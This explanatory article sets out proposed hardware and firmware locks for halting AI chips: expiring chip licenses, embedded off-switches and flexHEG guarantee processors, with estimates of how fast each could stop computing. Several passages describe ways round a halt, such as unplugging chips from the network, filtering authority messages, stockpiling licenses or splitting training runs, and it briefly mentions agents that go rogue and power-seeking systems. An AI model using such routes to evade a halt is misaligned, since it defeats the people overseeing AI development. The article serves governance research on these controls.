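# Remote disablement of AI chips: could hardware locks stop AI computing within hours?

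## What it means to disable an AI chip remotely

Disabling an AI chip remotely means stopping it from computing, or slowing it severely, without physical access to it. Since January 2024, researchers have published several designs for locks that would let a government or another authority do this after the chip is sold. The lock would be either in the chip or in the software that controls it. The first designs were mainly meant to counter smuggling by making a chip stop working if it reached a forbidden buyer. Later writers proposed using the same locks to halt AI development in an emergency. As of December 2026, such locks for AI chips exist only as published designs. Software that estimates a chip's location already exists, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, now requires some of its customers to run it.

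### Chips, firmware and signatures

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first used to draw video-game images), such as the H100. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its output. This takes far too much arithmetic for one chip, so developers split the work among thousands of chips in a data center, which pass partial results to one another over very fast links. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) gave the example of a leading developer training a model on more than 100,000 H100s, and wrote that the largest data centers then under construction would hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

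Regulators take an interest in the hardware because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. By one estimate, high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them need not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers.

The owner of a data center can stop its chips at any time by ending the job or cutting the power. Remote disablement matters when the owner will not do so, or when outsiders cannot verify that the owner has.

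An AI chip starts up under the control of firmware, low-level software stored on the device. Firmware runs before anything the customer installs, so it is a convenient place for a lock, provided the customer cannot replace it. Chipmakers guard against replacement with digital signatures. The maker generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and uses the private key, which stays secret, to compute a signature from the exact contents of a file. Anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot forge a new one, and changing a single character of the file makes the check fail. A chip that holds the public key can therefore check its firmware at every start and run only what the maker signed.

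Firmware signature checks are already common. According to Nvidia product documentation cited in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), the H100 checks its firmware's signature and blocks a return to older versions. A chip could use the same mathematics to recognize a message from a regulator, if the regulator held a private key and the chip's firmware contained the matching public key.

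### Location checks, chip licenses and shutdown commands

Talk of a "kill switch" for chips tends to run together three mechanisms that work quite differently.

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. It only produces information, so a chip in the wrong country keeps computing until somebody acts on the finding. This is the mechanism already in use. Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. O'Gara and colleagues' example of training a single leading model uses roughly 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes how a small program on the customer's servers gathers data about the GPUs, which the system combines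 with signal delays to estimate where they are. The tool was optional until November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would be mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs.

A chip license is a digitally signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work. (It is different from an export license, which is a government's permission for a sale.) In Petrie's design, the file identifies the chip, states how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal timer) it may run, and includes a number that prevents the owner from using the file twice. The chip counts down the cycles as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it has a new license.

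Since the license is only a small file, it can reach a chip that has no network connection, which is why the method is called offline licensing. Petrie suggests that in the simplest version, an owner could apply for licenses by email. To stop the chip, the authorizer, meaning whoever holds the secret keys that sign the licenses, stops issuing new ones. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. An owner can't prevent the shutdown by cutting the chip off from the outside world, because the chip stops when approval fails to arrive. The shutdown is delayed, however, until the chip has used up what its last license allowed.

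A shutdown command is a signal that tells the chip to stop. It could take effect within moments of arriving, but it works only if the chip receives it and acts on it, and an owner who wants to keep computing can block it by unplugging the network cable. Petrie expects that approved owners would also prefer occasional license files to a system that gave regulators remote access to their chips.

The mechanisms can work together. O'Gara and colleagues discuss location verification and offline licensing separately, but they also describe using location reports to find chips in countries under export controls and then deactivating them. The location check would give the reason to deactivate a chip, but another mechanism would have to deactivate it.

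Headlines also use "kill switch" for laws about AI models. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reported on a July 2026 US proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to throttle or fully shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Such an order depends on the company's compliance and would not put a lock in the chip.

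### From smuggling to emergencies

The idea of licensing chips in this way grew out of US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it later asked for technical ideas that could support the restrictions. Two reports from January 2024 explored such ideas, and Petrie credits both with proposing offline licensing. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote the other at RAND, a research organization that works largely for the US government.

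The CNAS report starts from the premise that smugglers were already getting AI chips past export controls and that stricter controls would hurt American firms. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, an "operating license" that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The report compares this to license keys for commercial software and notes that some companies already sell hardware on such terms. It finds that existing chips have much of the necessary technology, but not in a form that would withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close that gap. The report lists enforcing international agreements on AI as a later use.

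That later use soon became more prominent. Petrie's paper is still mainly about export controls, but it adds that regulators could withhold licenses more broadly if a leading AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a related device, a processor that sits beside the AI chip and certifies its behavior, has its most distinctive advantages in agreements between countries. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks inside each future chip, each checking separately for authorization. In one of its motivating scenarios, a leading laboratory finds that a typical way of building AI produces power-seeking systems that can develop bioweapons.

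*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the most explicit proposal for a pause. Its "Compute Pause Button" would prevent training runs above a fixed amount of computation, with 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations as one possible initial ceiling. Offline licensing is one of eleven mechanisms in the scheme, along with chip registries, production limits and hardware that could shut down an oversized cluster remotely or automatically. The paper acknowledges that several of these mechanisms, particularly those that need hardware changes, are not ready for use, and it does not assume that the political will exists.

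How quickly a lock must act depends on its purpose, and the proposals do not always make this clear. A slow lock is good enough against smuggling, because a buyer will not pay much for a stolen chip that stops working in a month. In an emergency, however, a month of further computing might be what the authority wanted to prevent. A design that suits customs enforcement may therefore be of little use in a takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, over months, weeks or less.

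### How fast AI is moving

Laws and court orders take months or years. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported AI chips, dates from May 2025 and was still pending in mid-November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The committee text would allow up to a year after enactment before chips need any security mechanism (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

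AI research is speeding up. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave it access to internal data over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) restate this finding as the company making as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

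The estimate is loose. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, METR found no bottleneck holding progress back.

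Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what it would imply if AI capabilities were growing twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, and the total has risen to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing power grows no faster than before, progress rises only with the square root of labor, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises this to very roughly ten times because easy ideas run out sooner at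 a faster pace. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Progress could compound if faster research yields better AI, which speeds up research again. In Cotra's "naive extrapolation", this leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That conclusion assumes a simple model and the middle of METR's range. At the low end, 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to compound. METR also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it could soon.

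If the pace of AI progress doubles, a rule with a one-year deadline allows two years' worth of progress at the old rate before it takes effect. That is a good reason to write the rule early, but doubling alone doesn't call for a lock that acts within hours, because very little further progress would happen if the lock took a week. Acting within hours starts to matter if the acceleration compounds until a week brings what used to be months of progress, or if a running system proves dangerous and does more damage the longer it runs.

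### Four tests of a fast-acting halt

Whether a measure is fast-acting depends on more than the chip. Four questions decide it:

1. How soon after the first sign of danger can someone with the authority to do so give the order?
2. How soon does the order reach the chip?
3. How soon does the chip then stop?
4. What share of all AI computing does the measure cover?

The answers to the first three questions are lengths of time, and their sum is the total delay. If officials need ten days to agree, it makes little difference whether the chips stop in a second or in an hour. With a chip license, the order is a decision to issue no more licenses. Nothing has to reach the chip, so almost all of the delay comes from the third question, how much work the chip's remaining licenses still allow. With a shutdown command, that third delay may be close to zero, but the command itself either reaches the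 chip within seconds or never arrives, which is the second question.

Speed cannot make up for a lack of coverage. A command that stopped a tenth of the world's AI computing within a minute would leave nine-tenths running, and developers who lost their own could rent some of what remained.

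## Building a lock into the chip

To stop a chip remotely, an authority needs a mechanism in the chip that checks for permission and can block an essential operation. James Petrie, alone or with co-authors, has published three designs for this kind of lock. The firmware license (2024) changes only the firmware on existing chips. The embedded off-switch (2025) adds thousands of small circuits to future chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs (2025), place a second processor beside the AI chip and enclose both in a protective case. In all three designs, permission can be set to expire. The designs differ in how soon a chipmaker could ship them and how finely they control what a chip does.

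### A license check in firmware

In 2024 Petrie set out to design the simplest lock that would work. Petrie wanted chipmakers to be able to deploy it within a year, preferably by updating chips already sold, without getting in the way of approved owners. The design therefore ignores what a chip is computing. A chip is either enabled or disabled, and each license extends the time it stays enabled.

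Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, roughly a week of continuous work on current AI chips. The public key for checking the regulator's signature is part of the firmware, so the owner cannot replace it without invalidating the manufacturer's signature.

The lock works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and starts only if the signature is genuine.
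2. The firmware looks for a license in the chip's permanent memory. The chip ID must match, the license number must be higher than any the chip has already used, the allowance must be a sensible figure (a negative one would fail), and the regulator's signature must be genuine.
3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and does no computing until it arrives.
4. If a license passes, the firmware records its number, adds its allowance to a usage meter and lets the chip work normally.
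5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the process returns to step 2.

Each license names one chip, so an owner cannot unlock thousands of chips with a single license. An owner may load several licenses in advance so that an approved chip runs without a pause between them. The rest of a partly used license is lost when the chip powers off, because saving it would require memory that the chip could rewrite but the owner could not.

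A meter could instead count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips or electricity. O'Gara and colleagues, who list these options, note that modern GPUs already track many of them. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip counts them and they correspond closely to running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. Many chips also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. The drawback is that a cycle spent forecasting the weather uses up as much of the license as one spent training a dangerous model.

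According to O'Gara and colleagues, a chip whose license has run out could either shut down or continue at reduced capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a RAND version in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1% of its performance. That would ruin the value of a smuggled chip, but in an emergency a data center of 100,000 chips would still have the computing power of 1,000, enough to run many copies of an existing model.

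Intel already sells something similar through its On Demand program, in which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. This is good evidence that a chipmaker can run a licensing system commercially, but weaker evidence that the lock would be secure. A company that wants one more function from an Intel processor has much less reason to break the lock than a laboratory or government whose AI program depends on unlocking its chips.

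### What the firmware lock needs from the chip

Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important. One is firmware verification with rollback protection. Verification alone would not be enough, because the owner could reinstall an older version that the manufacturer had signed before the lock existed. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. The chip will not start firmware whose version number is below the counter, so the old firmware stops working once the owner has installed the lock and raised the counter. A regulator would want to confirm this through attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement about its own state.

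The other is permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily modify. The chip needs it to store its ID and a record of used licenses. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents, use a license, then restore the copy and use the license again. Petrie suggests recording licenses in the same kind of one-way memory that holds the firmware counter, where each bit can change only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of such bits to spare, which would limit the number of licenses it could use in its lifetime. Each license would have to last longer, so a halt would take longer.

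A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a request containing random data each time it starts, and the regulator would sign that request. An old reply would not match a new request, so the chip would not need to record past licenses. The embedded off-switch, a later design, uses the same idea.

Petrie gives medium importance to attestation of license use, to duplicate meters and to packaging that reveals or resists tampering.

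The H100 already has firmware verification and rollback protection, which Nvidia's product brief attributes to a separate security device called the CEC. Petrie infers that the H100 must also have secure permanent memory, since the minimum version number has to be stored somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but the brief doesn't show how much of that memory is free. The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power. Ansari points out that engineers designed these counters to find faults and that software can reach them through the firmware, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the readings. Only Nvidia can confirm whether these parts are enough to make a usable lock.

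Petrie roughly estimates that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months. In the best case, a manufacturer could take 12 months to put the lock on both new chips and those already sold. Petrie argues that the lock is probably simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because those had to recognize a particular kind of computation and a license check does not. A version with stronger hardware protection would follow in two to four years and could use the same license files, so regulators would not have to start again. CNAS (2024) had also proposed starting with firmware updates on exported chips and hardening the hardware later.

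These figures cover the engineering work after a chipmaker decides to do it. Only the chipmaker can release the update, because the chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. More than two and a half years after the design appeared, no chipmaker has announced starting work on it. Six months is quick for the chip industry, but far too long if the work begins during a takeoff that lasts weeks.

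### Thousands of small locks in one chip

A firmware lock relies on checks in a few places, so an attacker who defeats one of them may be able to use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of security blocks, each of which checks the license and does a small part of the chip's work, to keep one defeated check from unlocking the whole chip.

That part has to be essential to the chip. In the paper's minimal example, a block acts as a switch for packets of data, sending a packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks might handle part of an addition. When a block has no permission, its switch or adder stops working and the chip produces wrong results. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving the switches and adders next to them intact.

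To renew its permission, each block goes through an exchange with the authorizer:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them out, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to sign a license for each nonce.
4. The controller delivers each license to the block that generated the nonce.
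5. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. If the license is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
6. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it performs. At zero, it stops.

Only the block has to be secure. The controller, the owner's computers and the network could all be in hostile hands, because a forged or altered license would fail the check in step 5. If the owner refused to pass on the messages, the chip would stop.

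The nonce has 128 bits, which makes a repeat extremely unlikely. Suppose that a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, renew every license twice a day for five years. The authorizer would issue about 36 trillion licenses. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old ones is about one in 10<sup>25</sup>. (The paper reaches the same figure, although its footnote counts only 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make a match ten times less likely still.)

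The blocks take up little room. Most of each one is the circuit that checks signatures, and engineers have built such circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which the paper rounds up to 40,000 to allow for the rest of the block. The random-number generator needs only about 70. The sum for a whole chip is then:

- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors
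- 400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.005, or 0.5%

This figure is a share of the transistors, so it only approximates the share of the chip's area, and it excludes the wiring that carries nonces and licenses. Designers often add ready-made circuits from other companies to their chips, and they could put the blocks where signal timing is less tight. The paper acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could still complicate the layout. Mistakes would also be hard to correct because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture, and faulty blocks could stop chips that are authorized to run.

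The messages may be a greater burden than the chip area. The paper estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, which is consistent with roughly 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes, at 16 bytes per nonce. A data center with 100,000 such chips would send out a billion nonces, or 16 gigabytes, at every renewal, and the authorizer would have to sign a billion replies. Enough servers could handle the signing, but operators who keep a data center off the internet to protect their models may object to a regular outflow of random-looking data, in which a thief could hide stolen information.

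### Why the default is off

The embedded design is a dead man's switch because a command to stop might never reach a smuggled chip, which could be in an unknown place, shielded from radio and offline. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) reached the same view about their own device in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, where they regard an expiring license as the only reliable remote off-switch.

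Each block's allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the block doesn't need to keep it in permanent memory, where an attacker could try to save a large allowance and restore it later. This also helps against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to carry it away, and it will be locked when it arrives. The owner cannot prepare by saving up license files, as with the firmware lock, because after a restart the blocks generate new nonces that no existing license matches.

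In an emergency, this gives the authority a second way to stop the chips. If it can cut a data center's power even briefly, the chips will stay locked after the power returns, even if their licenses had not run out.

The lock burdens ordinary users, who need new licenses after every restart. Large clusters break down often. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Many interruptions don't require switching a chip off, but some repairs do. If the authorizer took a day to answer, repaired machines would sit idle, so the authorizer would need to run an automatic service around the clock and be ready to turn that service off.

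The paper suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the whole chip. One variant replaces the random nonce with the block's ID and a running count of licenses. If a new license were issued every day for five years, each block of this kind would need about 2,000 bits of write-once memory.

### A second processor that checks the rules

FlexHEGs are an attempt to block some kinds of computing and permit others, which an on-off lock cannot do. The idea came from David Dalrymple. An early version, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), described certified firmware on the chip that would check compliance with a flexible set of rules agreed by several parties. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the fuller 2025 reports.

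The device has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data going in and out. The secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If it detects an intrusion, it erases their secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be public, so that rival governments could examine it for hidden controls. That would be difficult with an AI chip, whose design is a trade secret.

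A limit on the size of a training run shows what the second processor adds. A single chip cannot tell how large a run is, because it sees only its own part of the work. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to keep count:

1. Before the run, the operator switches each chip off and on to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor sets its count of arithmetic operations to zero.
2. When a chip sends a result to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log listing every chip that contributed and how many operations each performed.
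3. The receiving processor merges that log with its own. If the same chip appears in both, it keeps the higher number.
4. The sum of the log is the total computation behind the data. If the next operation would take the total over the limit, the guarantee processor blocks it.

Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000.

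Once a processor can verify such a fact, it can enforce a rule about it. Petrie and colleagues suggest rules on where a chip may operate, how many chips may work together and which devices may run a finished model. A rule could also require safety tests during training and stop the run if the model failed. An operating license might be necessary only for very large training runs. If a license expired, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that still allowed work in small clusters or the use of approved models.

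This precision could make an authority more willing to order a halt. Officials would hesitate to switch off every AI chip in a country, because businesses and hospitals run services on them. Stopping only the largest training runs would do far less harm. However, the authority would have to know which computing was dangerous. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, part of the danger comes from running existing models, and a rule that stopped only training would not prevent that.

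The guarantee processor is also limited in what it can detect. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also evade a size limit by training several smaller models separately and combining them into one system, with some loss of performance. The device was originally meant to enforce its rules automatically and report nothing to anyone. According to the 2025 overview, this is probably infeasible, at least at first, and early versions would need physical inspections and some sharing of information.

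Rules also need updating, and the guarantee processor would accept a new ruleset only if enough of the designated parties had signed it. Owners have little reason to install stricter rules, so Petrie and colleagues again rely on expiry. In their example, the chip stops unless its owner installs an update every three months, and the authorities could shorten this interval if the danger grew.

### Fitting the second processor to real hardware

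The guarantee processor would verify the AI chip's work by repeating a small sample of its calculations, so it does not have to match the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to keep up with one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100.

Encryption is more demanding. The device has to encrypt data that leaves the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne estimate takes about 75 operations per byte. On an H100, encrypting all traffic would take work equal to about 11% of the chip's computing power for the connection to its own memory, 3% for the fast links to neighboring chips, and 0.5% for the slower connection toward the wider network. Dedicated circuits could do this work, but it is still easier to place the guarantee processor near the edge of the server, where there is less traffic to encrypt, than next to the memory.

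Petrie and Aarne therefore favor the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data center. It already handles the data passing between racks of machines, and outside companies can make a replacement. Amazon, for example, uses its own Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers. Traffic on the fastest links within a rack does not pass through the controller, so monitoring the chips' activity there would require it to read their memory. An added component might also be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one inside the chip.

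The enclosure has to keep tools out while letting heat escape. A Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, and new racks carry the heat away in liquid-filled pipes that would have to pass through the enclosure's wall. Repairs are another difficulty, because an enclosure that technicians can open is easier to attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that the device keeps working after a few fail.

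The proposed outside research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its four projects would develop the enclosure, the guarantee processor, a reliable record of computations, and software to check that record against the rules. Estimated separately, the projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. If the parts fit easily into modern data centers, deployment could take two to four years. If not, deployment would have to wait until chip designers built the device into new products.

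For that slower route, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become obsolete for the most advanced AI work, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. If work started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. AI tools might shorten the design stage, but companies would still have to manufacture the new chips and replace the old ones.

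### Cost, readiness and precision

| | Firmware license | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Firmware only | New circuits throughout future chips | A second processor and an enclosure, built in or added later |
| What it can control | Whether a chip runs, and for how long | Whether a chip runs, and for how long | Also the size of training runs, location, cluster size and use of models |
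| Main cost | The chipmaker's engineering time | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors, and a more complex design | $10–100 million for research, then extra hardware for every server or chip |
| Estimated time | 3–6 months to develop, about a year to deploy | 18 months to 4 years to develop, about 4 more to spread widely | 2–4 years if easy to add, 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips if built in |
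| State in December 2026 | Published design | Published design | Published design, with a prototype for measuring power |

The times for the embedded off-switch come from the CNAS report's general estimate for locks and meters built into chips. Ansari applies that estimate to this group of designs. The 2025 paper gives no schedule of its own.

Ansari classes both the embedded off-switch and flexHEGs as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. According to Ansari, the off-switch's thousands of blocks provide redundancy but lie exposed across the whole surface of the chip. The flexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to shield, but the whole lock depends on it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip by handling all its data. Ansari suggests a staged approach that uses adapted versions of the counters in today's chips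 for domestic rules, where data centers cooperate, and enclosed processors for agreements between countries that distrust each other.

As of 2026, no working prototype of any of the three locks is publicly known, and no chipmaker has publicly promised to build one, though companies may have private projects. The one flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's electricity use in fine detail, which could help identify what the chip is doing but cannot stop it.

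In September 2026, Nvidia announced a product that the press called a kill switch. *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* (Hale, 2026) describes hardware and software safeguards for controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. One part, Sentry, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary, according to *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina). Sentry acts against a misbehaving agent, whereas a chip license determines whether the chip can compute at all. Nvidia's newest export measures resemble a lock even less. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) reports three new senior posts, including a chief compliance officer.

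Of the three designs, only the firmware license could plausibly be in use within a year of a decision to build it. It could also gain some of the precision of a flexHEG without new hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an authorizer could renew licenses only after auditors had received evidence that the chips were following agreed rules. Some processors can already produce part of that evidence by signing records of the software they run. The lock would still have only two settings. People would decide after the fact which uses deserved a renewal, so an owner who broke the rules could continue until the current license ran out.

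## How long a halt would take, online and offline

A shutdown command could stop chips within minutes, but only if their owners let it reach them. Withholding new licenses could take days to stop them, because each chip can keep running until it has done all the work its current license permits.

### Commands sent over a network

The best evidence of how fast one message can stop a large number of computers is a faulty update that CrowdStrike, an American security company, released by accident at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. The update went over the internet to a program that protects customers' computers, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected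 about 8.5 million machines, an average of 109,000 a minute. At that rate, a command would reach a million AI chips in just over nine minutes.

Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux machines. The owners of the affected computers had chosen to install CrowdStrike's software and had no reason to block its updates. But a developer that wanted to keep training a model would have a strong reason to disconnect. It could instead stay online and filter out messages from the authority.

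The accident also shows a conflict between speed and caution. CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on its main program, but it sent this kind of update to everyone at once. Afterwards it promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and to give customers more control over when and where they installed them. These are sensible precautions against mistakes, but either would slow a shutdown command.

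Many of the computers that crashed after CrowdStrike's July 2024 update were working again within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that it was July 29, ten days after the update, when about 99% of the affected program's Windows installations were back online. A deliberate shutdown command should be easier to reverse than a crash, but only if its designers have tested the restart as carefully as the shutdown.

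Some online halts need no new hardware. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account or limit the customer's access to chips, and Ansari classifies both measures as currently deployable. They do not affect chips that a developer runs on its own premises, and a suspended customer may find another provider in a country with looser rules.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates the readiness of many such measures. Data center controls, including kill switches for chips, get a high rating, meaning that they face no technological hurdle. Controls built into the chips get a low rating because they lack even working prototypes. However, a switch in the data center would be quick if the people who run the building cooperated, but otherwise of little use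 unless the authority had its own staff on site.

A network check can also act as a dead man's switch. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that contact a trusted server to confirm their location and restrict themselves if they can't. The server's operator could disable a particular chip by ignoring its messages. If each chip needed an answer every ten minutes, it would stop within ten minutes of the last one, even if its owner unplugged the network cable. But any network failure longer than ten minutes would also stop it. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the messages anonymous so that the operator can't single out one owner, though the operator could still stop every chip at once by answering none.

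### Waiting for licenses to run out

Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A 2-gigahertz chip runs 2 billion cycles a second, so the license lasts 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. At 1.7 gigahertz it lasts 6.8 days.

When the authorizer stops issuing licenses, some chips' licenses are about to expire and others have just been renewed. If renewals are spread evenly over the license period, chips stop at a steady rate, half of them within half a license period and all of them within a full one. With Petrie's license, half the chips would still be running about three days after the order to halt.

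If all the chips renewed at the same moment, they would stop together. The wait could then be short or long, depending on whether the emergency came just before a renewal or just after one.

Stored licenses make the wait longer. If each license lasts L days, a chip with k unused licenses can run for kL days after its current one expires. With four 6.8-day licenses in reserve, a chip could run for between 27 and 34 days after the order.

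If no chip has stored licenses when the halt is ordered, each has half a license period left on average. A data center could therefore still do as much computing as it normally does in that time, which is 3.4 days' worth with 6.8-day licenses.

A single large training run would get less computing done, because its chips have to work together. In a cluster of 16,000 chips on 6.8-day licenses, one license would expire every 37 seconds. The operator would do better to leave out the chips closest to expiry. If the run uses only the share f of chips with the most time left, it can last (1 − f)L before the first of them stops, where L is the license period. The work done is proportional to f(1 − f), so the best uninterrupted run uses half the chips for half the period. It does as much work as the whole cluster would in L/4, or 1.7 days in this example. Chips left out of the run could still operate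 finished models in small groups until their own licenses expired.

No published design recommends a license period for an emergency in which hours matter. O'Gara and colleagues leave license size as an open research question. Petrie writes that regulators can choose the number of licenses per chip to limit the burden on owners while keeping the ability to halt chips in an emergency. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes two licenses a day in one of its calculations. At that rate, a halt would stop half the chips within six hours and all of them within twelve. For network failures, however, the paper recommends licenses that last for days.

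### The price of a short license

Shorter licenses mean more signing. An embedded off-switch needs a separate license for every security block, so a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need a billion licenses at every renewal. Twice-daily renewal works out as follows:

1,000,000 chips × 1,000 blocks × 2 renewals ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 signatures a second

The table gives the same calculation for other periods, assuming that renewals are evenly spread and that chips run continuously and have no stored licenses.

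| License period | Half the chips stop within | All stop within | Signatures a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 278,000 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 23,000 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 11,600 |
| 6.8 days | 3.4 days | 6.8 days | 1,700 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 390 |

The firmware lock needs only one license per chip, so hourly renewal for a million chips would take just 278 signatures a second.

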